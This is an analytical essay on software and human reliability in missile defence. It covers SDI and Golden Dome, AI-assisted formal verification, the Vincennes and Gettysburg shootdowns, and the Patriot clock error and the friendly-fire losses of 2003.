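According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), SDI's managers denied that they or Reagan had ever aimed for a leakproof shield against an unlimited attack. They planned to deploy the system in three phases, and the first was meant only to make Soviet planners less sure of what an attack would achieve.

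Doubtful software is less of a problem if the shield is meant to strengthen deterrence. A Soviet planner who thinks the shield has an even chance of working has to allow for it, so the Americans gain some deterrence even if it would have failed. But an even chance would not justify an American president in giving up nuclear retaliation or taking more risks in a crisis. Parnas's argument is therefore decisive against the aim Reagan announced, but much weaker against the one his officials adopted.

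### The findings of 1988

Congress had asked the Office of Technology Assessment, its advisory agency on science, to examine whether the software was feasible. The agency's advisory panel included Parnas and Charles Seitz, a member of the Eastport group. The agency's analysts defined a catastrophic failure as a fall to 10 per cent or less of expected performance, so a shield built to stop 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it stopped 1,000 or fewer.

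The Office of Technology Assessment judged that there was a significant probability, "large enough to take seriously", that the system would fail in this way the first time anyone used it in a war. It did not put a number on that probability. It thought the system might not even pass the more realistic peacetime tests, and expected little improvement because software engineering was advancing slowly. It also thought there might always be unanswerable questions about how dependable the software was and how far to trust any estimate of its dependability.

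The analysts found no adequate model among existing systems, because telephone networks, air traffic control and earlier missile defences all differed significantly from a full missile shield. The long-distance telephone network was very dependable, but only after years of use and correction, and it had not faced enemy attack during its first half-hour of heavy use. The United States had experience only with software for terminal-phase defence. Adding the boost phase meant controlling technologies that nobody had used in battle, and adding the midcourse phase would probably make the software more complex than any in existence.

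A shield deployed in phases would keep changing to match new Soviet weapons, so its operators might never have a settled version they could learn to trust. The Navy had rewritten one of its command systems at least five times since the early 1960s. Each correction to a large program can introduce new errors, and eventually the corrections may introduce more than they remove.

SDI officials replied that the problems were manageable and that the armed forces had deployed other systems without testing them completely, including Minuteman missiles and the Navy's Aegis air defence. Minuteman is a poor comparison because, as Eastport pointed out, each missile works separately, so engineers can learn a great deal by testing single missiles. Aegis is more like SDI because it also tracks and engages many targets at once, but its crews can practise against real aircraft and target drones, and its engineers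 can correct it between encounters.

Officials had promised adequate testing, but a few years later Congress's auditors found that SDI's managers did not plan to test the system as a whole before deploying it, as Time reported. The shield "was never built", as Jacky notes, so nobody found out whether the software would have worked.

### Golden Dome and cheaper proofs

In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a new missile shield, now named Golden Dome, and asked for orbiting interceptors to strike missiles in their boost phase. The timing problem remains. General Guetlein's plan to keep people in the loop in peacetime and automate as the threat grows resembles Eastport's idea of arming the system in stages, and it has the same weakness, since a surprise attack could come before the system is automated.

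The geometry has not changed either. The Eastport Study Group assumed that an orbiting weapon could reach targets 2,000 kilometres away. At that range it covers about 2.5 per cent of the Earth's surface, so about 40 weapons must be in orbit for each one within reach of a given launch site. At half the range, the number rises to about 160. A constellation this large probably has to be decentralised, as Eastport recommended.

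Writing the software is a much smaller obstacle than it was. In 1985 Smith cited an estimate that SDI would need at least 10 million lines of code, which people would have had to write. AI models now write large programs from descriptions in ordinary English. This is close to the automatic programming that Parnas wrongly doubted would become practical. His objection that a program generator needs a reliable description of the task was stronger.

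Proofs now take less work too. The verification of seL4, an operating system core of about 9,000 lines of code, had already passed Parnas's limit of 500, but it took 20 person-years. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in work with a partner, Theorem. In some cases Claude first found and repaired errors. One result, for a library for a family of computer chips called RISC-V, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library, which do one thing at a time, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

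Such proofs answer several of Parnas's objections. He thought that only tiny programs could be proved correct, and that people could not trust long proofs that nobody else had read. A computer now checks every step, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof or how tedious it is to read. A proof also covers every input within its limits, including rare combinations that testers would never have tried. For the properties proved, this removes much of the danger that a small programming error will have a large effect.

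Engineers can only partly answer Parnas's doubts about many computers working at once while some fail. The RISC-V result covers single-threaded programs, whereas a shield would run on hundreds of computers exchanging messages. Engineers can prove that a network still works after losing, for example, any two of its five computers. But such a proof covers only the failures they specify in advance, and an enemy will try to cause others.

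The libraries were also suitable for proof, unlike a missile shield. Everyone agrees that a program should not read or write outside its own memory, and engineers can state this rule exactly without knowing anything about the program's users or enemies. Nobody can specify as precisely how to tell a warhead from a decoy that a rival has never shown. A neural network may find differences that no human expert could describe, which answers one of Parnas's complaints about expert systems. But it has to learn them from examples, and a sensible enemy hides its best decoys until the war.

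AI may also weaken Parnas's point about repairs. A model that can find and correct an error and prove something about the correction within minutes might conceivably do so between the first wave of an attack and the next, though not in the 73 seconds of the earlier example. It would also have to work out what had gone wrong from a few confusing sensor readings, and the new software would then control weapons without having been realistically tested.

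Smith's argument still stands, because it never depended on how much work proofs take. Even if a computer-checked proof had correctly shown that the Greenland radar's software was free of memory errors, the software would still have reported the moon as an attack. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, takes the same position, although he developed one of the leading programs for checking proofs. He writes that a theorem about the real world is a theorem about a mathematical model of it, and that "things could go rogue tomorrow" however accurate the model is today.

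The value of proving that a program meets its requirements depends on where the dangerous errors are. egdaylight, a blogger on computing, quotes the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson's judgement that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If she is right, such proofs would prevent few accidents. But much of the software in use has been through years of testing, which removes many programming errors. The software of a missile shield would go into its first battle with more of those errors, so proofs could do more good there than in most systems. They still would not catch mistakes in the requirements, such as a failure to allow for radar echoes from the moon.

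## Aegis warships, Iran Air Flight 655 and the Navy jet shot down in 2024

SDI officials pointed to Aegis, the US Navy's main air defence system, as a weapon that the armed forces had deployed without complete testing. On 3 July 1988 an Aegis cruiser, USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The captain decided to fire when the crew believed that a fighter was diving at them, although the ship's computers had recorded a climbing aircraft with an ordinary civilian transponder code. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down one of the Navy's own jets. The captain again made the decision to fire, but this time much of the ship's equipment was also faulty.

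### How far Aegis can act alone

On current ships, Aegis links radars to missiles, guns and electronic warfare equipment, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. Its computers track many aircraft at once, choose a weapon for each threat and can launch it. Older systems automated less. SAGE, the air defence network of the 1950s, created tracks automatically and showed operators which defences were in range, but at first the operators had to order the attack, according to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank.

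The crew decides how much Aegis does by itself. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for the manuals of naval combat systems in general, distinguishes manual, semi-automatic and automatic ways of assigning a weapon to a threat. It also mentions "doctrine", rules that the crew enters to adjust the system's automatic reactions. Vincennes was running several such rules. One sent an IFF query to nearby tracks every minute, and another labelled an unidentified aircraft an assumed enemy if it was flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 to 2,200 knots.

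In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre calls the most automatic Aegis setting "full auto-special". He accepts such settings on a crewed ship, where somebody is watching and can turn the system off. He thinks it would be vastly riskier to switch one on, point the ship at enemy territory and send the crew ashore.

Rich Calabrese, a director at Lockheed Martin, which develops Aegis, says that the system has in theory always been able to run fully autonomously and that crews choose how far to trust it. In The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis*, he argues that attacks now happen so fast that "there's really no time for the operator to be in the loop". People can still veto what the system is about to do. His argument is convincing for a cruise missile a few seconds away, but the crew of Vincennes had about seven minutes.

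They also had a human in the loop. To launch a missile, several people had to select a weapon, assign a radar to guide it and authorise firing, and the captain had to turn a key. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was in automatic mode but had a "hold fire" order set, and the other was out of service.

### Seven minutes on 3 July 1988

The fullest account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. His superiors, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added comments, which do not always agree.

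That morning Iranian gunboats had fired on Vincennes's helicopter. The cruiser and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery pursued them and opened fire at 10:13 local time. Four minutes later Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used.

Vincennes's radar immediately detected the Airbus, 47 nautical miles away. An operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as American orders required for every aircraft coming from Iran. At 10:19 the ship began sending radio warnings. About a minute later, the sailor responsible for identification reported a possible F-14, an American-built fighter that Iran also flew, and another sailor attached that label to the aircraft on the large screens.

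At 10:21 the crew of the Vincennes told the task force commander that they would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed, but told them to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable data link and could not check the identification himself. When the aircraft reached 20 miles, the captain, Will Rogers, held his fire because the ship's sensors had not picked up a fighter's radar. In the last half minute he heard that the aircraft was descending towards him. He turned the key at 10:24:05, and two missiles hit the Airbus 38 seconds later. The Airbus was at 13,500 feet, still climbing and inside its airway.

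### What the system recorded and what the crew reported

The first serious mistake concerned the IFF reply. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III replies, but only military aircraft use Mode II, and Airbus had never built an aircraft that could send it. Flight 655 sent Mode III, code 6760, throughout its flight, and Aegis recorded no other reply for it.

But the identification sailor also had a separate control box, which displayed replies from the area he had set it to query. He selected Flight 655 as it left the runway and did not adjust the box for almost 90 seconds, so it kept querying the area around the airport after the Airbus had left. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried signals unusually far. The box showed a Mode II reply with code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military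 aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. If so, the signal was genuine and the sailor attributed it to the wrong aircraft.

The differences over altitude were even larger:

| Distance from ship (nautical miles) | System's record | What individual crew members remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 feet, climbing | 12,000 feet, then descending |
| 15 | 11,000 feet, climbing | 7,700 or 7,800 feet |
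| 12 | 12,370 feet, 380 knots | 7,800 feet, 445 knots, descending |
| 10 (launch) | 12,950 feet, 385 knots | 7,000 to 8,000 feet, or 10,000 feet and descending |
| 8 (impact) | 13,500 feet, 383 knots | About 7,000 feet |

The right-hand column comes from interviews days later, so it shows what people remembered, which may differ from what they said at the time. The ship recorded the radio warnings but not the circuit on which Rogers received his reports. In the warnings, the crew gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet, all close to the system's figures. The sailor who spoke on the military frequency later testified that the aircraft had begun descending between 25 and 20 miles out.

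The figure of 7,800 feet may have come from the Airbus's fall into the sea. Fogarty found that one supervisor remembered reading it at a time when the plane was already falling, 33 seconds after the missiles had hit.

Fogarty believed that the captain had heard correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then a petty officer who was supposed to keep everyone informed started calling out that it was descending, although his own screen showed it climbing. By the end he was shouting. Fogarty suggested that the petty officer had mixed up altitude and range, or had called out ranges that others took for altitudes. The Airbus was at 12,000 feet when it was 14 miles away and at almost 13,000 feet at 10 miles, so the two numbers were easy to confuse, but only the range was falling.

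The crew also remembered a speed of about 445 to 450 knots, but the system never recorded more than 385 before impact. Neither speed was good evidence of a fighter. Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400 knots, while airliners of this type climbed at 350 to 370 and cruised at 450 to 460.

The mistaken account of the aircraft's flight persisted after the engagement. Admiral Crowe initially told the public that the aircraft had been diving, outside its normal corridor, at more than 500 miles an hour, which is about the speed the crew remembered. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares these statements with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all three.

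### The reused track number

The wrong figures may also have come from a change in the number that identified the aircraft on the ships' shared data link. Vincennes first labelled Flight 655 as track 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS Sides, reported it as 4131. Vincennes's computer correctly matched the two tracks and replaced its own number with the frigate's. About three minutes later, a British destroyer, HMS Manchester, joined the link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone on Vincennes who entered the old number would then have seen figures for the strike aircraft instead of Flight 655.

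At least one fire-control operator saw the other aircraft's data. He selected 4474 for five seconds, when the aircraft with that number was flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed the crew remembered. But Fogarty ruled out a crossover, in which two aircraft share one number at the same time, and his timeline does not show that the operator told anyone what he had seen. The other aircraft was also above 11,000 feet, so it does not explain the 7,800 feet. Still, the theory is hard to dismiss completely, because investigators could not recover what Rogers and his two main advisers had selected on their own consoles.

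### Display, stress and expectation

The displays made it hard to notice that the aircraft was climbing. The large screens in front of the captain showed aircraft on a flat map and could not show their current altitude. Altitude appeared only as a number on a small readout, so an operator had to remember earlier readings to know whether an aircraft was climbing. The map also showed the airway as a single line, although it was 20 miles wide. Rogers considered it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles from the centre. After visiting a mock-up of the control room, Crowe recommended showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

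Better screens would probably have helped, but the correct altitude was already available. The officer advising Rogers on the air threat had it on a readout in front of him, and Crist criticised him for passing on the petty officers' reports without looking at the readout.

Stress helps explain why he did not look. One of the ship's guns had jammed with a round in it, so Vincennes turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent most of them on the gunboats. In the final minute or so, the inexperienced operator in charge of ship air defence pressed the wrong button five times when the computer prompted him to select a weapon.

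The IFF mistake is harder to blame on stress, because a calm operator could also have forgotten to move the control box. Expectation probably mattered more. Iran had moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas eight days before, and intelligence officers had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had attacked another American ship, USS Stark, by mistake. A Navy medical team called what happened next "scenario fulfilment", in which people convinced that they face a fighter may unconsciously distort or reject evidence to the contrary.

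The crew's recent experience also misled them about how likely an aircraft was to be an airliner. In the month before, American ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft, and only two were airliners. But crews challenge the aircraft that worry them, so this count underrepresented airliners. Bandar Abbas had ten airline departures scheduled for 3 July, compared with one F-14 patrol a day in the previous week and perhaps two by other fighters. These figures suggest that a departing aircraft was more likely to be an airliner, although less strongly during a battle, since Iran had sent up fighters when it fought the Americans in April.

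Two crew members on the frigate Sides read the aircraft's civilian code and concluded that it was an airliner, and their captain judged that it was no threat to his ship. But unlike the Vincennes, the Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not flying towards it.

On Vincennes, one officer jumped up and said that the aircraft might be an airliner, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. By then the aircraft had been labeled an F-14 for about a minute. Later reports started from that label, so what seemed to Rogers to be several checks had a common cause. Four people supported the claim that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe doubted that they had reached this conclusion independently.

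### Who was to blame

Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he received. Crist thought the last report of a descending aircraft "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive. In his view, Rogers would have had to fire even if the aircraft had not been labelled an F-14, because an unidentified aircraft was still flying towards him during a battle and ignoring his warnings. Crist's view fits the record better, because Rogers had already let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point when one piece of evidence was missing, and a correct report that it was climbing might have made him wait again.

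If Crowe was right, the causes lay earlier, in the rule that presumed every aircraft from Iran to be an enemy and the decision to fight gunboats near an airport. Crist ordered a correction to the rule. Crowe put the principal responsibility on Iran for starting the battle and letting an airliner fly into it. But Fogarty recorded that Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the engagement, and some analysts blamed Rogers's aggressiveness, according to doc.surf's *Iran Air Flight 655*.

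The warnings are also disputed. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* cites a report by the UN's civil aviation agency, which said that Vincennes had used the wrong frequency and addressed a non-existent Iranian F-14. That description fits the five warnings on the military frequency better than the four on the civilian emergency frequency, the last of which came from Sides. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy to monitor the civilian emergency frequency, and he admitted that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

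Nobody in the Navy faced disciplinary action, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported, and the U.S. Department of Defense withdrew an administrative censure that Crist had reported. The Navy promised better displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. The men were using screens that hid what they most needed to know, so the distinction in Time's headline on the leaked findings, *Blaming Men Not Machines*, is too neat. A 1992 thesis, which The Black Vault has published, looked for the causes in the ship's organisation and circumstances rather than stress.

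### What the case implies for human control and for automation

Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his system. This is the best argument the incident provides for trusting machines more, but it concerns a person reading accurate data, not a machine deciding to fire. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify an aircraft's type.

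An automatic Aegis would have followed whatever doctrine the crew had entered. Under the rule for very fast, high aircraft, it would not have fired on the Airbus. Under a rule to fire at 20 miles on anything that kept approaching, as Vincennes had proposed, it would have shot the airliner down about a minute and a half sooner than Rogers did. Rogers held fire at 20 miles, against his own rule, because he had doubts, and an automatic system would have done so only if someone had programmed that exception.

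Automation would have been more useful as a check on the crew. Someone had entered "F-14" into the system even though it had recorded no military transponder reply for that track, and a fairly simple program could have flagged the conflict. It could also have warned everyone that the aircraft was climbing.

The case also counts against the view that human approval is a safeguard in itself. Rogers approved the shot without examining the evidence, because he had delegated that to people he trusted. Under what Crist called "command by negation", his officers acted unless he overruled them. He was in effect "on the loop", supervising his crew as an operator might supervise an autonomous weapon. Scharre argues that a human fail-safe works only if training and military culture make people take an active part in the system's decisions. He was referring to Patriot missile crews who trusted a machine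 too much, whereas the officers on Vincennes placed too much trust in one another.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Thirty-six years later, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. Hours after the group first attacked the Houthis in Yemen, the Houthis fired drones and anti-ship cruise missiles at the ships, earlier than Gettysburg's crew expected. Early on 22 December 2024, an F/A-18F fighter that had been refuelling other jets was coming in to land on the carrier when its two crew members saw a missile rise from Gettysburg and turn towards them. They ejected before it hit, and both survived.

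About a minute later Gettysburg fired at a second F/A-18F. The pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind. The crew had mistaken both jets for Houthi cruise missiles. They also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire, Business Insider reported.

The Navy released a 152-page investigation in December 2025. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that commanders have a code word for possible friendly fire, "bittersweet", but saw the danger too late to use it. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the most detailed account of the findings.

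Much of the equipment that should have identified the jets was faulty or limited, mostly for separate reasons. Gettysburg's IFF failed intermittently, sometimes displaying old replies or failing to match replies to tracks. The sailors on duty did not know this, so they had no reason to suspect the ship's equipment if a friendly aircraft's reply went missing. Link 16, the radio network on which American forces share positions, had repeatedly dropped out in the days and hours before the ship fired. The crew had also reduced the main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead had problems with its radar too.

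Training had suffered because Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. It had rejoined the group three days before the incident and had taken no part in planning that day's attack. The Navy's summary, which SeaWaves reproduced, lists this lack of integrated training first.

The captain, Justin Hodges, decided to fire. Investigators found that he had a poor understanding of the situation and that his team could not help him regain a clear one. People in the control room disagreed about what they were shooting at, and calls to cease fire were unheard or ignored. The investigation judged his decision "neither responsible nor prudent" (Task & Purpose quotes this as "neither reasonable nor prudent") and found that people at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy replaced Hodges a little more than a month later, but blacked out the names and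 punishments in the report.

This verdict is much harsher than the one on Rogers, partly because the investigators used a different standard. Fogarty asked whether Rogers had acted reasonably on what his crew told him. In 2025 the Navy asked whether the decision was right given all the information available to the captain, including the faults in his equipment that he could have understood and allowed for. Rogers's decision would have been hard to defend by that standard too, since the correct altitude was on a screen beside him.

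More automation might not have saved the jet. If the rules had treated a missing IFF reply as grounds to fire, an automatic Aegis would have attacked both aircraft and perhaps the third. Scharre expects a person in the loop to stop a weapon from repeating its mistake. The Gettysburg case only partly supports this, because the crew repeated their own mistake once before holding their fire.

The fault also affected other ships. A Navy officer told The War Zone that the IFF problem existed "across the board", and another said the service had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting deficiencies in Aegis. Over 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting, so other crews may have relied on the same faulty identification when they decided whether to fire.

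## Patriot missile batteries and their errors in 1991 and 2003

The crew of USS Vincennes misread accurate data, whereas American Patriot crews in 2003 trusted a system that reported missiles where there were none. Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in the first two weeks of the Iraq War, killing three airmen. In 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

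### How a battery fires

According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a Patriot battery has one radar, eight launchers and a control station. A battalion usually has six batteries. The Army designed Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying over Europe at up to about Mach 2. Crews would run it in one place for only a few hours, then move so that the enemy could not find them.

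Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot system on and off for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes two firing modes. Semi-automatic mode keeps a human in the loop, while automatic mode leaves one on the loop. The operator can still abort a missile in flight in both modes.

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the rules for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard would have fired only in a nuclear war, when almost any risk of error was acceptable. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is far more air traffic and aircraft are harder to identify. In early studies, Hawley found Patriot's rules too brittle for use against ordinary aircraft, and when the system entered service in 1984, the Army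 told crews not to use the automatic mode.

Scuds fly at about Mach 5, and intercepting one involves too many steps in too little time for a person to control each step. During the Gulf War, Patriot crews therefore switched their batteries to automatic mode to fire at the missiles.

### The clock error at Dhahran

To avoid responding to stray echoes, Patriot checks each possible missile before engaging it. The radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it should appear next. The radar then examines only a small region around that point, called the range gate. If the object is there, the system confirms it as a Scud and tracks it. If the computer has the wrong time, it puts the range gate in the wrong place and the check fails.

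Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so the computer had to multiply the count by one tenth to get seconds. Computers store fractions as sums of halves, quarters, eighths and so on, and no finite sum of these equals one tenth, just as no finite decimal equals one third:

$$\frac{1}{10}=\frac{1}{2^4}+\frac{1}{2^5}+\frac{1}{2^8}+\frac{1}{2^9}+\frac{1}{2^{12}}+\frac{1}{2^{13}}+\cdots$$

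The computer had only 24 bits for the number and cut off the rest. According to Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, the stored value was $0.1\times(1-2^{-20})$, which is too small by about 0.000000095. Each tick of the clock therefore lost about a ten-millionth of a second. On 25 February 1991 the battery at Dhahran, called Alpha Battery, had been running for about 100 hours, or 3,600,000 ticks:

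$$3{,}600{,}000\times 0.1\times 2^{-20}\approx 0.3433\ \text{seconds}$$

This is exactly GAO's figure, but the distances are less consistent. GAO's auditors calculated a gate shift of 687 metres, which assumes a Scud speed of 2,000 metres a second, yet they also gave the speed as about 3,750 miles an hour, or 1,676 metres a second. Arnold (2000), in *The Patriot Missile Failure*, uses this lower speed, which gives a shift of about 575 metres.

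| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift according to GAO (metres) | Shift at 1,676 m/s (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 276 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 414 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 575 |

The conclusion is the same whichever speed is used. Israeli recordings had shown that the range gate shifted by 20 per cent of its width after 8 hours, and Army officials said that Patriot would fail to track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent. Since the shift grows in proportion to running time, it would reach 50 per cent after 20 hours. Alpha Battery had been running for 100 hours, five times that long, so its shift would have been 250 per cent.

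To predict a missile's position, the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses. If both times are slow by the same proportion, nearly all of the error cancels when the computer subtracts one from the other. For pulses a second apart, the remaining error would be about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels less than 2 millimetres. Skeel found that the error had stopped cancelling because of an attempt to improve the software. Programmers had added a more accurate way of converting clock time to cope with fast missiles, but had inserted it in only some of the half a dozen or so places where the program needed it. The computer was therefore subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one, and the full 0.34 seconds went into the prediction. If the program had used the old conversion everywhere, the gate would have been in almost the right place despite the clock error.

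### Two weeks' warning

The Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama received the Israeli recordings on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. American units had no such recordings because their commanders feared that attaching a data recorder might shut the system down. The office released corrected software on 16 February, but nobody used the recordings to calculate how long a battery could run before it could no longer track targets. Officials assumed that crews did not run their batteries for eight hours or more at a time, since Patriot's designers had never intended such long use. But these batteries stayed in one place to guard airfields and ports.

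Accounts differ on whether anyone warned the crews. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), based on internal Army documents, reports that technicians thought the problem minor and sent no alert. GAO describes a message of 21 February warning users that "very long run times" could shift the gate. GAO's version is more convincing because it gives a date and details of the message. But the message gave no time limit, so it would have been of little use to a crew. Rebooting the system reset the clock and took only 60 to 90 seconds. If Alpha Battery had done this every eight hours, the shift would never have exceeded 55 metres.

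The corrected software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February, according to The Seattle Times, and Dhahran on 26 February, according to GAO. The Scud struck on the 25th. Major Larry Hollars, who commanded the battalion, watched it on a monitor in his bunker and could see that Alpha Battery's radar was not tracking it. By then the Scud was about 20 miles from the air base, or roughly 20 seconds away at the speed GAO gives, which was too little time even to restart the computer.

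This was an unusually well understood technical failure. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) uses it to argue against the theory that accidents in complex systems are unavoidable, because engineers knew the cause and had already written the fix. The Army was more cautious and called the clock error only the most likely explanation. A working clock would have given the battery a correct range gate and a chance to fire, but might not have saved the soldiers. The Army credited Patriot with shooting down nearly every Scud, but Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether it could hit them at all.

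### The Tornado

Hawley writes that the Army came out of the Gulf War "very full of itself" about Patriot. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of the dangers of the automatic mode, but his conversations with the people responsible for the system and its training "got nowhere". The Army then reduced Patriot crews' training and level of experience.

In 2003, Patriot's task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing both men on board. The aircraft was returning to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait, and had just begun its descent.

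According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer recognises hostile missiles by their flight profile and other signs, such as the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide. A fast aircraft descending towards the battery met them. The screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew, and the system's IFF query received no reply.

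The Tornado's IFF should have replied. It had passed a check on the ground, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. They thought its power supply had probably failed in a way that might not trigger a cockpit warning. If the crew had known, they would have followed special procedures. The loss therefore combined a technical failure in the aircraft with a misinterpretation by the battery's computer.

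The battery had few other ways to identify the aircraft. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only through a neighbouring battery's radio. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) considers this relay too slow to have helped during the supposed attack. The crew had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. McCarthy describes Mode 1 as a double check on the encrypted Mode 4, and the inquiry found that the missing Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely. But a power failure could have disabled both modes at once, so Mode 1 may not have been an independent check.

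The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, but the word here means that the battery was working apart from its battalion. The summary doesn't specify the battery's firing mode, but it says that the crew launched the missile and had about one minute to decide. Hawley blames the automatic mode for both 2003 losses, and his account implies that the batteries were using it. The British summary is better evidence of who fired, because the board had witness statements from both countries and was reconstructing this one shot. The crew probably made the decision themselves, relying on information from the computer.

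How much time the crew had is also uncertain. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives a figure of less than ten seconds, but Hawley may be counting from a later point, such as the unanswered IFF query. The difference matters because the inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Crews with a minute to spare could have learned to wait, but the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

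### The F-16

About two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt. Patriots had regularly been locking on to friendly aircraft, according to a pilot Ding quotes, and aircrews did not know where the batteries were. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot, wrote in his last e-mail home that avoiding Patriots was one of his main concerns.

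The Patriot battery never fired at the F-16; the F-16's pilot fired at the battery. The battery's radar may have misidentified the aircraft or simply been tracking it. Ding nevertheless counts the incident as one of Patriot's three friendly-fire engagements, and CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* similarly counted three failures to tell friend from enemy.

### The F/A-18

White died on 2 April, when a Patriot shot down his F/A-18 near Karbala as he flew back to his carrier. The two accounts of the shootdown disagree on what the radar detected and what the officer in charge ordered.

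US Central Command, which ran the war, released a summary of its investigation in December 2004. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted the battalion's command centre, which labelled the jet's path as that of a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real, and the command centre ordered the launch of two interceptors. The summary doesn't explain how anyone could confuse an aircraft with a much faster missile.

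Hawley later offered an explanation, writing that the system was tracking a ballistic missile that did not exist and that investigators later attributed the track to interference between radio signals. The interceptor flew towards the false track, turned on its own radar to find the target, and hit White's aircraft, which was nearby. Ding adds that Patriot radars close to one another could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. His sources for this include a paper by Theodore Postol, who called it an informed guess.

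If Hawley and Ding are right, the second battery's report did little to confirm the first. Two radars that interfere with each other can both show a missile that isn't there, but the crews treated the reports as independent.

Accounts of the order also differ. After the Tornado was hit, commanders wanted a further check before any shot, so they had crews put their launchers on standby. The batteries stayed in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, the tactical director at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only for crews to prepare. The first available launcher fired at once because the batteries were still in automatic mode. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

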